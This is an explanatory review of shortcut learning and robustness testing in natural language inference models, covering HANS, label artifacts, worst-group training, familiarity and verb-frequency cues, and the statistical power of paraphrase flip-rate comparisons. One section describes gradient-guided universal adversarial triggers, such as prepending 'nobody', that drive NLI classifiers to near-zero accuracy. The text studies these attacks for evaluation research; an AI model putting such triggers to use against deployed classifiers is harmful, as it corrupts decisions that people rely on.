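The four models scored 50–55% overall, but their scores by label show that they were not guessing at random. Random guessing gets about 50% on each label, while always answering "entailed" gets 100% on one label and 0% on the other, so both average 50%. The four models were much closer to always answering "entailed".

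MNLI scores did not reveal the failure because few MNLI pairs could expose it. Of the 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. A model that followed the shortcut on all of these pairs would mislabel 0.07% of the training set. More than half of the 261 pairs have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn to treat them as an exception and keep using the shortcut on other pairs.

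A flip rate would have missed the problem too, since a model that always answers "entailed" never flips.

Difficulty does not seem to explain why models fail on the not-entailed pairs in HANS, since people do about as well on them as on the entailed pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested 95 crowd workers, who were 75% accurate on entailed pairs and 77% accurate on not-entailed ones. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did find HANS harder than MNLI, on which workers in another study had scored 92%.

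The training data seems to be the main cause. Earlier research had shown that the same version of BERT could match verbs to their subjects, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its size, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on both labels, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

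BERT could score perfectly after retraining without having learned to analyse the sentences. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra data and tested the model on those types. Before retraining, BERT had correctly labeled all the entailed pairs with passive premises. When the extra data contained not-entailed passives but no entailed ones, its accuracy on the entailed passives fell to 0%. BERT had apparently learned to label pairs with passive premises "not-entailed", so it now failed on the other label.

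### Added words and the contradiction label

Negation words such as "nobody" have the opposite effect on the labels, because models associate them with contradiction. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for single words that make a model mislabel almost any SNLI pair when added to the front of the hypothesis. The search starts with a neutral word such as "the" and uses the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to small changes in the input, to find words that push predictions towards a wrong label. It then repeats this step with the best candidate.

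Wallace and colleagues searched with ESIM and DA and held out a third model, DA-ELMo. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent before the change and its average accuracy with the five strongest words for each gold label.

| Gold label | Examples of added words | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody, never, championship | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | nobody, sleeps, nothing | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.0 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
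| Contradiction | joyously, talented, inspiring | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

Adding a word lowers ESIM's accuracy, averaged over the three labels, from 87% to 28%. The model loses nearly all its accuracy on entailed and neutral pairs but only 8 points on contradictions. DA labeled 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions with "nobody" in front of the hypothesis.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the added words with those associated with each label in SNLI's hypotheses, using the same PMI measure as Gururangan and colleagues. The two lists matched closely, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. They also added words with a high PMI for contradiction without running the search. DA's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". "Tv" and "naked" have nothing to do with negation, so a model must have learned to link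 them to contradiction from the hypotheses that workers happened to write.

Contradictions probably resisted the triggers because the models relied on word overlap to recognise entailment. A word added to the front of every hypothesis cannot raise the overlap with every premise, and usually lowers it. Wallace and colleagues suspect this but did not test it directly. But in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell to 27% with triggers designed to read like ordinary English and to 23% with the older kind.

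The pattern still appears in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), where accuracy on SNLI fell from 91% to below 1% for entailment, from 88% to 1–10% for neutral, and from 80% to 60–67% for contradiction. A search for a word that would turn neutral predictions into entailment chose "mars", which another search had chosen to turn entailment into contradiction. The neutral predictions therefore probably changed to contradiction too, although the accuracy figures do not include the new predictions.

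These accuracies overstate the failure a little, because adding "nobody" to a sentence may change its meaning. A person might read "nobody a man is sleeping" as a clumsy denial and reasonably answer "contradiction". Adding "championship" makes a sentence odd without denying anything, but ESIM still labeled only 0.8% of entailed pairs correctly when that word came first.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested models by adding phrases that do not logically change the label. In one test they appended "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, and in another they appended "and false is not true". They expected the strong negation word in the second phrase to make models wrongly predict contradiction. On the genre-matched pairs, six models averaged 70.5% accuracy before any change, 53.3% with the first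 phrase and 47.2% with the second.

The models lost 23 points with "and false is not true" and 17 with "and true is true", so most of the loss occurred without any negation. Naik and colleagues found that the best models did not label more entailed or neutral pairs as contradictions. Instead, the models made more false "neutral" predictions, probably because the extra words lowered the overlap with the premise. Without a breakdown of the errors, the result would have looked like evidence that models rely on "not".

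This seems to conflict with the effect of "nobody" in SNLI, but the tests differ. "Nobody" is a much stronger cue than "not" because SNLI's workers used it almost only in contradictions. It also came first in the sentence, whereas Naik and colleagues put their phrases at the end and used a different dataset.

In some of their other tests, most or all examples have the same label, so a model's bias toward or against that label can distort its average score. One test replaces a word with its opposite, changing "I love the Cinderella story" to "I hate the Cinderella story", and the gold label is always contradiction. The six models scored between 4% and 36%. About 87% of their errors were predictions of entailment, because the two sentences share nearly every word. The same models would have scored well on entailed pairs with equally high overlap.

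### Accuracy on the worst group

To measure the effect of negation on unaltered pairs, researchers can divide a dataset by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides MNLI this way into six groups, using the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". The worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the six groups. The counts below come from a later description of the same training set, in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

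| Gold label | Hypotheses with a negation word | Hypotheses without one |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

Contradictions make up 76% of the hypotheses with one of these negation words, far above the 48% that Williams and colleagues reported, probably because they counted many more kinds of negation. Entailed and neutral hypotheses with a negation word make up 1.7% of the data, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than two percentage points of average accuracy.

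Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on this data in the usual way. It reached 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group, although it had learned to label at least 99.9% of every group's training pairs correctly. The ordinary training objective is the average error over all pairs, which gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data. Their alternative, called group DRO, minimises the largest of the six group averages:

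min over models of ( max over groups g of the average loss in group g )

The change had almost no effect when BERT was trained until it fit the training data perfectly, because every group's loss was then close to zero. It worked when training stopped early, as the table shows.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, full length | 82.5 | 65.7 |
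| Group DRO, full length | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The last model has the lowest average accuracy of the four. If the worst group is about 1% of the test set, a 12-point gain on it raises the average by only about a tenth of a point, and the small losses on larger groups outweigh that. Failures on a rare label likewise have little effect on the overall flip rate.

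The method has one clear weakness. Researchers have to know the cue in advance, so worst-group accuracy would not have uncovered "tv" or "championship".

### Entailment that holds in one direction

A high score on a deliberately difficult subset can also come from artifacts. Levy/Holt is a dataset of short statements, each with one verb phrase and two arguments, such as "John shopped in IKEA" and "John went to IKEA". The first statement entails the second, but not vice versa. The directional subset contains such one-way pairs in both orders, one labeled entailed and the other not-entailed, so its labels are balanced.

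*Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) reports that RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the directional subset, scored 82.9 on a scale where a random classifier gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. It scored lower on the whole dataset (77.7) and on a subset that requires telling paraphrases from unrelated statements (79.1), which people find easier. The higher score on the harder task was suspicious, so the researchers checked it in several ways.

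- They trained the model on one subset and tested it on the other. The model trained on the directional subset scored 9.9 on the paraphrase subset, and the model trained on the paraphrase subset scored 0.2 on the directional one.
- They asked the model to tell paraphrases from one-way entailments, which also requires a sense of direction. It scored 26.9. A version that read each pair in both orders, and so could not use direction at all, scored 19.8.
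- They replaced every premise with the word "true". On the directional subset, the model could still score 48.9 from the hypotheses alone.

The hypothesis-only score was much higher than on any other subset. The researchers did not identify the cue, but a likely one is how general the verb is. Shopping somewhere entails going there, so the hypothesis contains the general verb in the entailed pair and the specific verb in the reversed pair. A classifier that answers "entailed" for general verbs and "not-entailed" for specific ones would do well without the premise. Reversing each pair balances the labels but also creates this cue.

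The researchers acknowledge that the scores cannot simply be subtracted, so they do not know how sensitive RoBERTa was to direction. Their evidence shows that the score of 82.9 does not measure that sensitivity.

### Familiar statements and frequent verbs

Large language models also bring cues from the text they were trained on. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines two of these cues in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all of which are now outdated. A model may answer "entailed" because it remembers the hypothesis as a fact, whatever the premise says. It may also answer "entailed" when the hypothesis uses a more common verb than the premise.

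In a test of familiarity, each model first judged whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. The premise's verb phrase was then replaced with a random one, while the names stayed the same. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the new premise could be "George Bush resided in Texas". Almost every pair was now not-entailed, so the answer "entailed" was probably wrong. The three models gave that answer about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true (1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times). A manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were entailed, which may account for part of the difference.

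McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in the original pairs with other real names of the same type. For example, "India exports tons of rice" might become a statement about a different exporter and food. The hypothesis gets the same replacements, so the label stays the same. When they used common names, GPT-3.5's recall, its accuracy on entailed pairs, dropped from 92.3% to 55.3%. Its precision, the share of its "entailed" answers that were correct, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%.

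If both labels are equally common, these figures also determine the model's accuracy on not-entailed pairs. With recall R and precision P, the model wrongly answers "entailed" on a share R × (1 − P) / P of those pairs.

| GPT-3.5 on Levy/Holt | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on not-entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 92.3 | 44.4 | 68.3 |
| Common names substituted | 55.3 | 74.9 | 65.1 |

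Average accuracy fell by only 3 points because a 37-point loss on entailed pairs was nearly cancelled by a 30-point gain on the others. The model was less robust than that average suggests, since the new names changed it from answering "entailed" too readily to answering it too rarely.

McKenna and colleagues then divided the test pairs by whether the familiarity cue pointed to the gold label. The cue points to the gold label when a familiar hypothesis is entailed or an unfamiliar one is not. The table uses the same 0–100 scale as the directional study. RTE-1 is the first PASCAL challenge, one of the sources of PaRTE.

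| Model | Levy/Holt, cue right | Levy/Holt, cue wrong | RTE-1, cue right | RTE-1, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were close to random when the cue was wrong. The gaps on RTE-1 are smaller, and PaLM's nearly disappears.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes familiarity bias to a model's pretraining, and the success of a hypothesis-only baseline to how people made the dataset. Familiarity is therefore not strictly a label-dependent artifact, but it can distort a score in the same way if familiar hypotheses are mostly entailed. Balancing the dataset's vocabulary would not remove the problem, and a classifier trained only on the hypotheses could easily miss it.

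The frequency cue has a more legitimate basis, because specific statements entail general ones and general verbs are usually more common than specific ones. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, give the example of "whisper", which entails "talk". In the word database WordNet, they found that general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific verbs below them.

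They also found the pattern in MNLI and RTE. On their scale, the verbs in RTE's entailed pairs had an average frequency of 60.9 in the premise and 62.2 in the hypothesis. In not-entailed pairs, the averages were 73.0 in the premise and 60.1 in the hypothesis. Because the hypothesis averages hardly differ between the labels, a hypothesis-only baseline would probably not detect this cue, which depends on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Since these are averages, a few very common verbs could account for much of the difference.

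Cheng and colleagues tested four language models on Levy/Holt pairs where the more frequent verb pointed to the right label and on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. They then fine-tuned the models on separate entailment data and retested them. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, not adjusted for random guessing.

| Model | Before fine-tuning: cue right | Before fine-tuning: cue wrong | After fine-tuning: cue right | After fine-tuning: cue wrong |
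|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The gaps before fine-tuning could arise because the models used verb frequency or because pairs that go against the usual pattern are harder. The effect of fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the models used verb frequency. The three smaller models gained 7 to 18 points on pairs where the cue was right, but changed by only −3 to 2 points where it was wrong. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in inference therefore came from pairs that the cue already favoured.

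### Word overlap and negation in newer models

The frequency gap therefore persists in language models that people still used in 2025. There is less evidence on word overlap in newer models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports new results, but for BERT, an old model, fine-tuned on MNLI. It scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, but only 9.5% on the not-entailed pairs built to test the lexical overlap shortcut. That last score varied by about 10 points either way between training runs.

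The same researchers retrained BERT with a method that discounts shortcuts they had found using a language model and statistical tests. Accuracy on those pairs rose to 54.3%, still about what random guessing would get, and results varied widely across three runs (a standard deviation of 19 points). The HANS average rose only to 63.8%, and MNLI accuracy slipped to 83.7%.

A HANS score for a more recent model is harder to interpret. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from 2025, scored 52.3% when prompted with a few examples. Amplifying some of the model's internal components that handle sentence structure raised the score to 54.9%. The paper gives no results by label, so readers can't tell whether Gemma was guessing or answering "entailed" to nearly everything, and these two failures would need different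 remedies.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. Qwen2.5-72B did best on the metaphor datasets in which premises and hypotheses share the most words, which the researchers took as a sign that overlap influences its answers. The model could be using overlap as a cue for entailment, or similar sentences could be easier to compare. Separate scores for each label on high-overlap pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

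Some recent models still handle negation poorly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on affirmative and negated prompts. Llama-3.1 answered 95.5% of the affirmative prompts and 54.6% of the negated ones correctly, and all six models did much worse on the negated prompts. The prompts were not entailment pairs, so the result does not show that the models would answer "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "not".

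The strongest models can now follow sentence structure in tasks where it matters. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six models were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. If valid and invalid arguments are equally common, a model with 99.6% accuracy must be right on at least 99.2% of each. But the average over all the models was 81.7%, and the best and worst were 47.7 points apart, so not every model has improved this much.

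Syllogisms have a fixed form, so a model that handles them well could still use overlap as a shortcut on ordinary text. HANS would test this more directly, but label-by-label HANS results for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. They would be easy to produce. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) adapted HANS for large language models with 3,000 pairs for each shortcut, split equally between the labels, so anyone who runs that test can report accuracy for each label.

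## Paraphrase flips on entailed and not-entailed examples

Comparing flip rates between the two gold labels can also help researchers interpret a paraphrase test, since a model that relies on an artifact may flip more often on one label than on the other. Verma and colleagues found no meaningful difference on PaRTE and took that as a tentative sign that their data had no label-dependent artifacts. The comparison is easy to make, but it can miss large artifacts or show a difference when there are no artifacts.

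### How Verma and colleagues built PaRTE

The source was the 2,400 test pairs of the first three RTE challenges.

1. A paraphrasing model wrote three new versions of every premise and every hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in total.
2. The researchers discarded versions that were too close to the original. They measured closeness by the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two together, and set the limit at 0.75. This left 956 premises and 1,493 hypotheses.
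3. Crowd workers judged whether each new sentence was grammatical and rated from 0 to 100 how well it kept the original meaning. The researchers kept 550 premises and 800 hypotheses that were grammatical and scored above 75.
4. They matched the new sentences with the original pairs, using the highest-rated version where several had passed. Of the 2,400 pairs, 914 had at least one usable paraphrase, and these produced 1,178 examples.
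5. They checked by hand whether the original label still held, and dropped 52 examples.

The grammar check guards against the flaw of FrameNet+, and the hand check matters because even good paraphrases can shift the meaning slightly. In one published example, the premise says the cost of security at a G8 summit "is expected to top" $150 million, and the paraphrase says it "will top" that sum. The label stays the same because the hypothesis is that more than $150 million will probably be spent. If the hypothesis had stated the cost as a certainty, the same change could have turned a doubtful pair into an entailed one.

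| Rewritten sentence | Examples before the hand check | Examples after | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise only | 415 | 402 | 3.1% |
| Hypothesis only | 631 | 602 | 4.6% |
| Both | 132 | 122 | 7.6% |
| Total | 1,178 | 1,126 | 4.4% |

Without that check, the flip rate would have counted some correct changes of answer as failures. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a much larger set of automatic tests on four tasks, including entailment. The tests use 36 kinds of edit that should either change a model's output in a known way or leave it unchanged. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but when the researchers read 937 of these failures, they found that only about 62% were real.

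Some of the 1,126 examples come from the same original pair. An original pair with a usable paraphrase of both sentences appears three times, once with a new premise, once with a new hypothesis, and once with both. The counts before the hand check imply that 132 originals appeared three times and 782 once, so about a third of the examples came from those 132 pairs.

### How often the models changed their answers

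Verma and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: a simple network that averages word vectors (BoW), another that reads the words in sequence (BiLSTM), and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They also asked GPT-3, without any training examples, whether the premise entails the hypothesis. All five models are now outdated, and GPT-3 dates from 2020.

The table gives the published accuracies and flip rates in percent. The last four columns are calculated from these figures, since the number of flips and the change in accuracy together determine how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

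| Model | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, paraphrased pairs | Flip rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate if first right | Flip rate if first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoW | 53.99 | 54.70 | 15.27 | 82 | 90 | 13.5 | 17.4 |
| BiLSTM | 51.59 | 51.24 | 16.69 | 96 | 92 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 72.11 | 72.55 | 9.50 | 51 | 56 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa | 83.83 | 82.59 | 7.99 | 52 | 38 | 5.5 | 20.9 |
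| GPT-3 | 80.90 | 79.12 | 10.12 | 67 | 47 | 7.4 | 21.9 |

BERT became slightly more accurate on the paraphrases although it changed 107 answers. Verma and colleagues noted that GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but flipped more often, so better performance might not bring more robustness. However, GPT-3 flipped only seven more answers than BERT (114 against 107), a difference well within chance.

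All five models flipped more often when both sentences were paraphrased than when only one was. For RoBERTa, the published gap of 4.83 points corresponds to 15 flips in 122 examples against 75 in 1,004. The standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so it could be due to chance, as could the gap for each of the other models. The agreement among the five models is some support, but less than five independent results would give, because they all answered the same 122 examples. The result is still plausible, since paraphrasing two sentences gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

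### What equal flip rates can hide

Verma and colleagues plotted each model's flip rate separately for examples with entailed and not-entailed gold labels. They saw no "meaningful differences" and wrote that this "might suggest" that their dataset "does not contain statistical irregularities based on the RTE labels". They reported no significance test. Their inference about the dataset is weak, though cautiously worded.

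Suppose a model flips on a share f of ordinary examples and on a different share g of examples that contain a cue it relies on. If a share cE of the entailed examples and a share cN of the not-entailed ones contain such a cue, the gap between the two flip rates is

FE − FN = (cE − cN) × (g − f)

The gap is zero if the cues are equally common in both labels. It is also zero if the model ignores the cues, because g then equals f. The invented cases below assume that the model flips on 10% of ordinary examples and never on examples with a cue, which makes a gap easiest to detect. All figures are percentages.

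| Case | Entailed examples with a cue | Not-entailed examples with a cue | Flip rate, entailed | Flip rate, not-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cues equally common in both labels | 40 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation words as common as in MNLI | 2.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| A cue in half of one label's examples | 0 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

The second case is plausible because high word overlap could mark entailed pairs while negation marks not-entailed ones. A model that relied on both would look stable, and equally so on both labels. The third case uses Sagawa and colleagues' counts of negation words in MNLI, and its gap is less than one point, which would take about 25,000 examples per label to detect reliably.

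PaRTE's models also had little opportunity to learn cues peculiar to the RTE challenges. They were trained on MNLI, apart from a choice among training rounds based on their accuracy on paraphrased RTE development pairs. If a phrase were common in not-entailed RTE pairs but predicted nothing in MNLI, the models would not have learned to treat it as evidence, and it would not affect their flip rates. The comparison can therefore detect only cues that RTE shares with MNLI or that GPT-3 learned in pretraining.

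Training a classifier on single sentences from the RTE data is a direct test for the missing cues. Such classifiers have stayed near chance on hypotheses and done somewhat better on premises. The code for PaRTE, StonyBrookNLP's *parte*, has an option to train on hypotheses alone, but the paper reports no results from it.

Paraphrasing can also have opposite effects on accuracy for the two labels even when their flip rates are equal. Poliak's thesis includes a forerunner of PaRTE, made with a different paraphrasing program from 339 original test pairs. Each original has three paraphrased versions, with a new premise, a new hypothesis, or both. The models trained on MNLI were less accurate on the paraphrased versions of entailed pairs than on the originals, but more accurate on the paraphrased versions of not-entailed pairs.

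Invented numbers show how flip rates would miss this.

| Gold label | Examples | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 500 | 30 | 10 | 8% | −4 points |
| Not-entailed | 500 | 10 | 30 | 8% | +4 points |

The flip rates are equal and overall accuracy does not change. But 60 of the 80 flips go from "entailed" to "not-entailed", because a wrong answer on a not-entailed pair is always "entailed". A model that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment would show this pattern.

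Incorrect labels, as well as overlap, could explain Poliak's result. He gave each paraphrase the label of its original without checking that the label still applied, and a paraphrase that drifts in meaning is more likely to break an entailment than to create one. Some of the models' apparent errors on entailed pairs may therefore have been correct answers. PaRTE's hand check deals with much of this problem, so counting flips in each direction for each label would be more informative there than in the thesis.

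The thesis also shows how much a robustness score depends on its definition. Poliak counted a model as robust on a group only if it gave the same answer to the original and all three paraphrased versions. RoBERTa did so on 61.65% of the 339 groups and the BiLSTM on 61.36%, a difference of one group, although RoBERTa was 73.3% accurate and the BiLSTM 55.1%. On PaRTE, where each paraphrase counts separately, the BiLSTM changed its answer twice as often as RoBERTa.

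### Why unequal flip rates need not mean an artifact

A gap between the labels would not have been proof of an artifact either. As the table of PaRTE results shows, RoBERTa flipped on 5.5% of the examples that it first got right and on 20.9% of those that it first got wrong. If the model is more accurate on one label than on the other, its flip rates will differ for that reason alone. With a share a of right answers on a label, the expected flip rate is

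F = a × 5.5% + (1 − a) × 20.9%

At 90% accuracy this gives 7.0%, and at 70% it gives 10.1%. This 3-point gap can arise without any cue if one label is harder. An artifact could make one label harder, but so could the subject matter or the number of unclear cases.

Models probably flip more often on their wrong answers because they are less confident in them. Verma and colleagues left the analysis of confidence to later work, but Arakelyan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured how strongly models favoured one label by the standard deviation of the three label probabilities, which is 0.47 when one label has all the probability and 0 when the three are equal. This standard deviation was about 0.1 lower on paraphrases that changed the prediction than on the original pairs.

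In newer models on another task, paraphrasing also flips a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that was 76.3% accurate on the original wording, lost 5.8% of its right answers under paraphrase and corrected 13.5% of its wrong ones. For the older GPT-3.5, which was 52.3% accurate, the rates were 13.2% and 15.5%. In PaRTE, too, the two rates are close for the models near chance and far apart for the accurate ones. Unequal accuracy on the two labels therefore confounds robustness measurements more for better models.

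Not-entailed examples might also flip more often because they include neutral pairs, on which people disagree. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kalouli and colleagues in which annotators agreed substantially less often on neutral pairs than on entailments and contradictions, across several datasets. When the right answer is debatable, a small change of wording can reasonably change the answer. Such flips would concentrate on not-entailed examples even if annotators had no writing habits that favoured that label.

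Comparing flip rates only among examples that the model first got right would remove most of the effect of unequal accuracy. On PaRTE, this would leave RoBERTa with 52 flips in 944 examples. The examples it first got wrong would need a separate comparison. With only 38 flips in 182 examples, the gap in flip rates between the labels would have to be about 17 points to show up reliably.

### How large a gap PaRTE could detect

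An experiment that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) define statistical power as the probability that a test detects a real effect, and follow the convention that it should be at least 80%. They concluded that underpowered experiments were common in language processing research. They advise against calculating power from a study's observed effect and recommend trying a range of assumed effects instead.

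Assume that half of PaRTE's 1,126 examples are entailed, which gives 563 per label, and that a model flips on 8% of each, roughly RoBERTa's rate. The standard error of the difference between the two flip rates is

SE = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 563 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 563) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. A test at the usual 5% level has 80% power when the true gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.5 points. That is a large gap relative to an average of 8%, as it would mean flip rates of about 5.7% on one label and 10.3% on the other. An uneven split of the labels, such as 60% to 40%, barely changes the standard error. The calculation uses only the number of examples and the flip rate, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model scores, automates calculations of this kind.

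Reusing each original in three examples adds to the uncertainty. If a model changes its answer when the premise is paraphrased, it is more likely to do so when both sentences are paraphrased, so the three examples carry less information than three unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to correct the standard error for groups of related questions. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

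PaRTE's groups are small, so the correction is modest. At the extreme, a model either flips on all the versions of an original or on none. The variance then grows by the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of examples:

(782 × 1² + 132 × 3²) / 1,178 = 1.67

The standard error grows by the square root of this, a factor of 1.29, to 2.1 points. The true standard error must lie between 1.6 and 2.1 points, because a new premise and a new hypothesis do not always have the same effect. The table gives the power for several assumed gaps.

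| True gap between the labels | Power if all examples are independent | Power if repeated originals always flip together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 24% | 16% |
| 3 points | 46% | 30% |
| 4.5 points | 80% | 58% |
| 6 points | 96% | 82% |

The test would therefore be more likely than not to miss a 3-point gap, which is what unequal accuracies of 90% and 70% would cause. It is even weaker for models that flip more often. For the BiLSTM, which has a flip rate of 16.7%, the gap would have to be at least 6.2 points for the test to have 80% power. Using all five models does not solve this problem, because they answered the same examples and an unrepresentative sample would affect them all.

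To argue that two rates are the same, a researcher chooses the largest gap that would still be negligible before seeing the data, then checks whether the plausible range for the true gap lies entirely within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests and resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

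PaRTE is too small to show that the flip rates for the two labels are equivalent within 2 points. Even if the rates had been identical in the sample, the 90% interval for the gap would have extended 2.7 points to either side. Establishing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,150 independent examples per label, assuming the true rates are equal. The three RTE test sets contain 2,400 pairs in total.

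### Flip rates by label in other studies

Arakelyan and colleagues avoid two of PaRTE's difficulties by including only items that a model initially labeled correctly and by using test sets of up to 10,000 pairs. Their models are of the same generation as PaRTE's. On MNLI, the results were similar across labels. For the other datasets, the table gives the percentage of items for which at least one of five paraphrases changed the prediction.

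| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 46.5 |

On SNLI, predictions changed 7 points less often for contradictions than for entailments, although Arakelyan and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across labels. A typical model there had about 2,900 correct items per label, so the standard error of a difference is about 1 point. On ANLI, the models got so few items right that only about 100 to 150 remained per label. The standard error is then 6 or 7 points, and the differences between labels could all be chance.

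The SNLI gap has the size and direction we would expect if cue words survived paraphrasing. For example, a paraphrasing model probably changes "asleep" to "sleeping" or a similar word, and both are cues for contradiction in SNLI, so a model that associates sleep with contradiction would keep its answer. But a sentence about a sleeping man also contradicts a caption about a man running, so a model that understood both sentences would keep its answer just as often. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to compare flip rates on contradictions with and without the usual cues.

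*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) shows that the type of edit can determine which label loses accuracy. Aluguvelly trained the small model ELECTRA on SNLI and altered the test pairs in ways meant to preserve the label. One edit replaced words with emoji, and another added a slang filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" (to be honest) to the end of the hypothesis. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.9% with emoji and to 80.2% with fillers, so the edits look about equally damaging on average. The table gives accuracy in percent after each edit, first with SNLI's three labels and then with neutral and contradiction merged into not-entailed.

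| Gold label | Emoji, three labels | Filler, three labels | Emoji, merged | Filler, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 85 | 71 | 85 | 71 |
| Neutral | 80 | 77 | 89 | 94 |
| Contradiction | 78 | 93 | 90 | 98 |

Emoji reduced accuracy most on contradictions, while fillers reduced it most on entailments and barely affected contradictions. After merging, the emoji results are almost even across the labels, but the filler results range from 71% to 98%. Exact flip rates cannot be calculated because the original accuracies by label are missing. The contrast between the edits does not depend on those accuracies, since both columns use the same model and pairs.

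None of the fillers occurs in SNLI's training data, so they cannot have become associated with a label there. According to Aluguvelly, ELECTRA treated the unfamiliar words as content and predicted contradiction more often. It cannot read emoji, and when it lost the words that carried the contradiction, it predicted other labels. If that is right, the fillers caused very unequal results without any artifact in the test data, although ELECTRA may have learned its tendency to predict contradiction from SNLI. Comparing flip rates by label would have suggested a problem with one edit but not the other, even though both used the same dataset.

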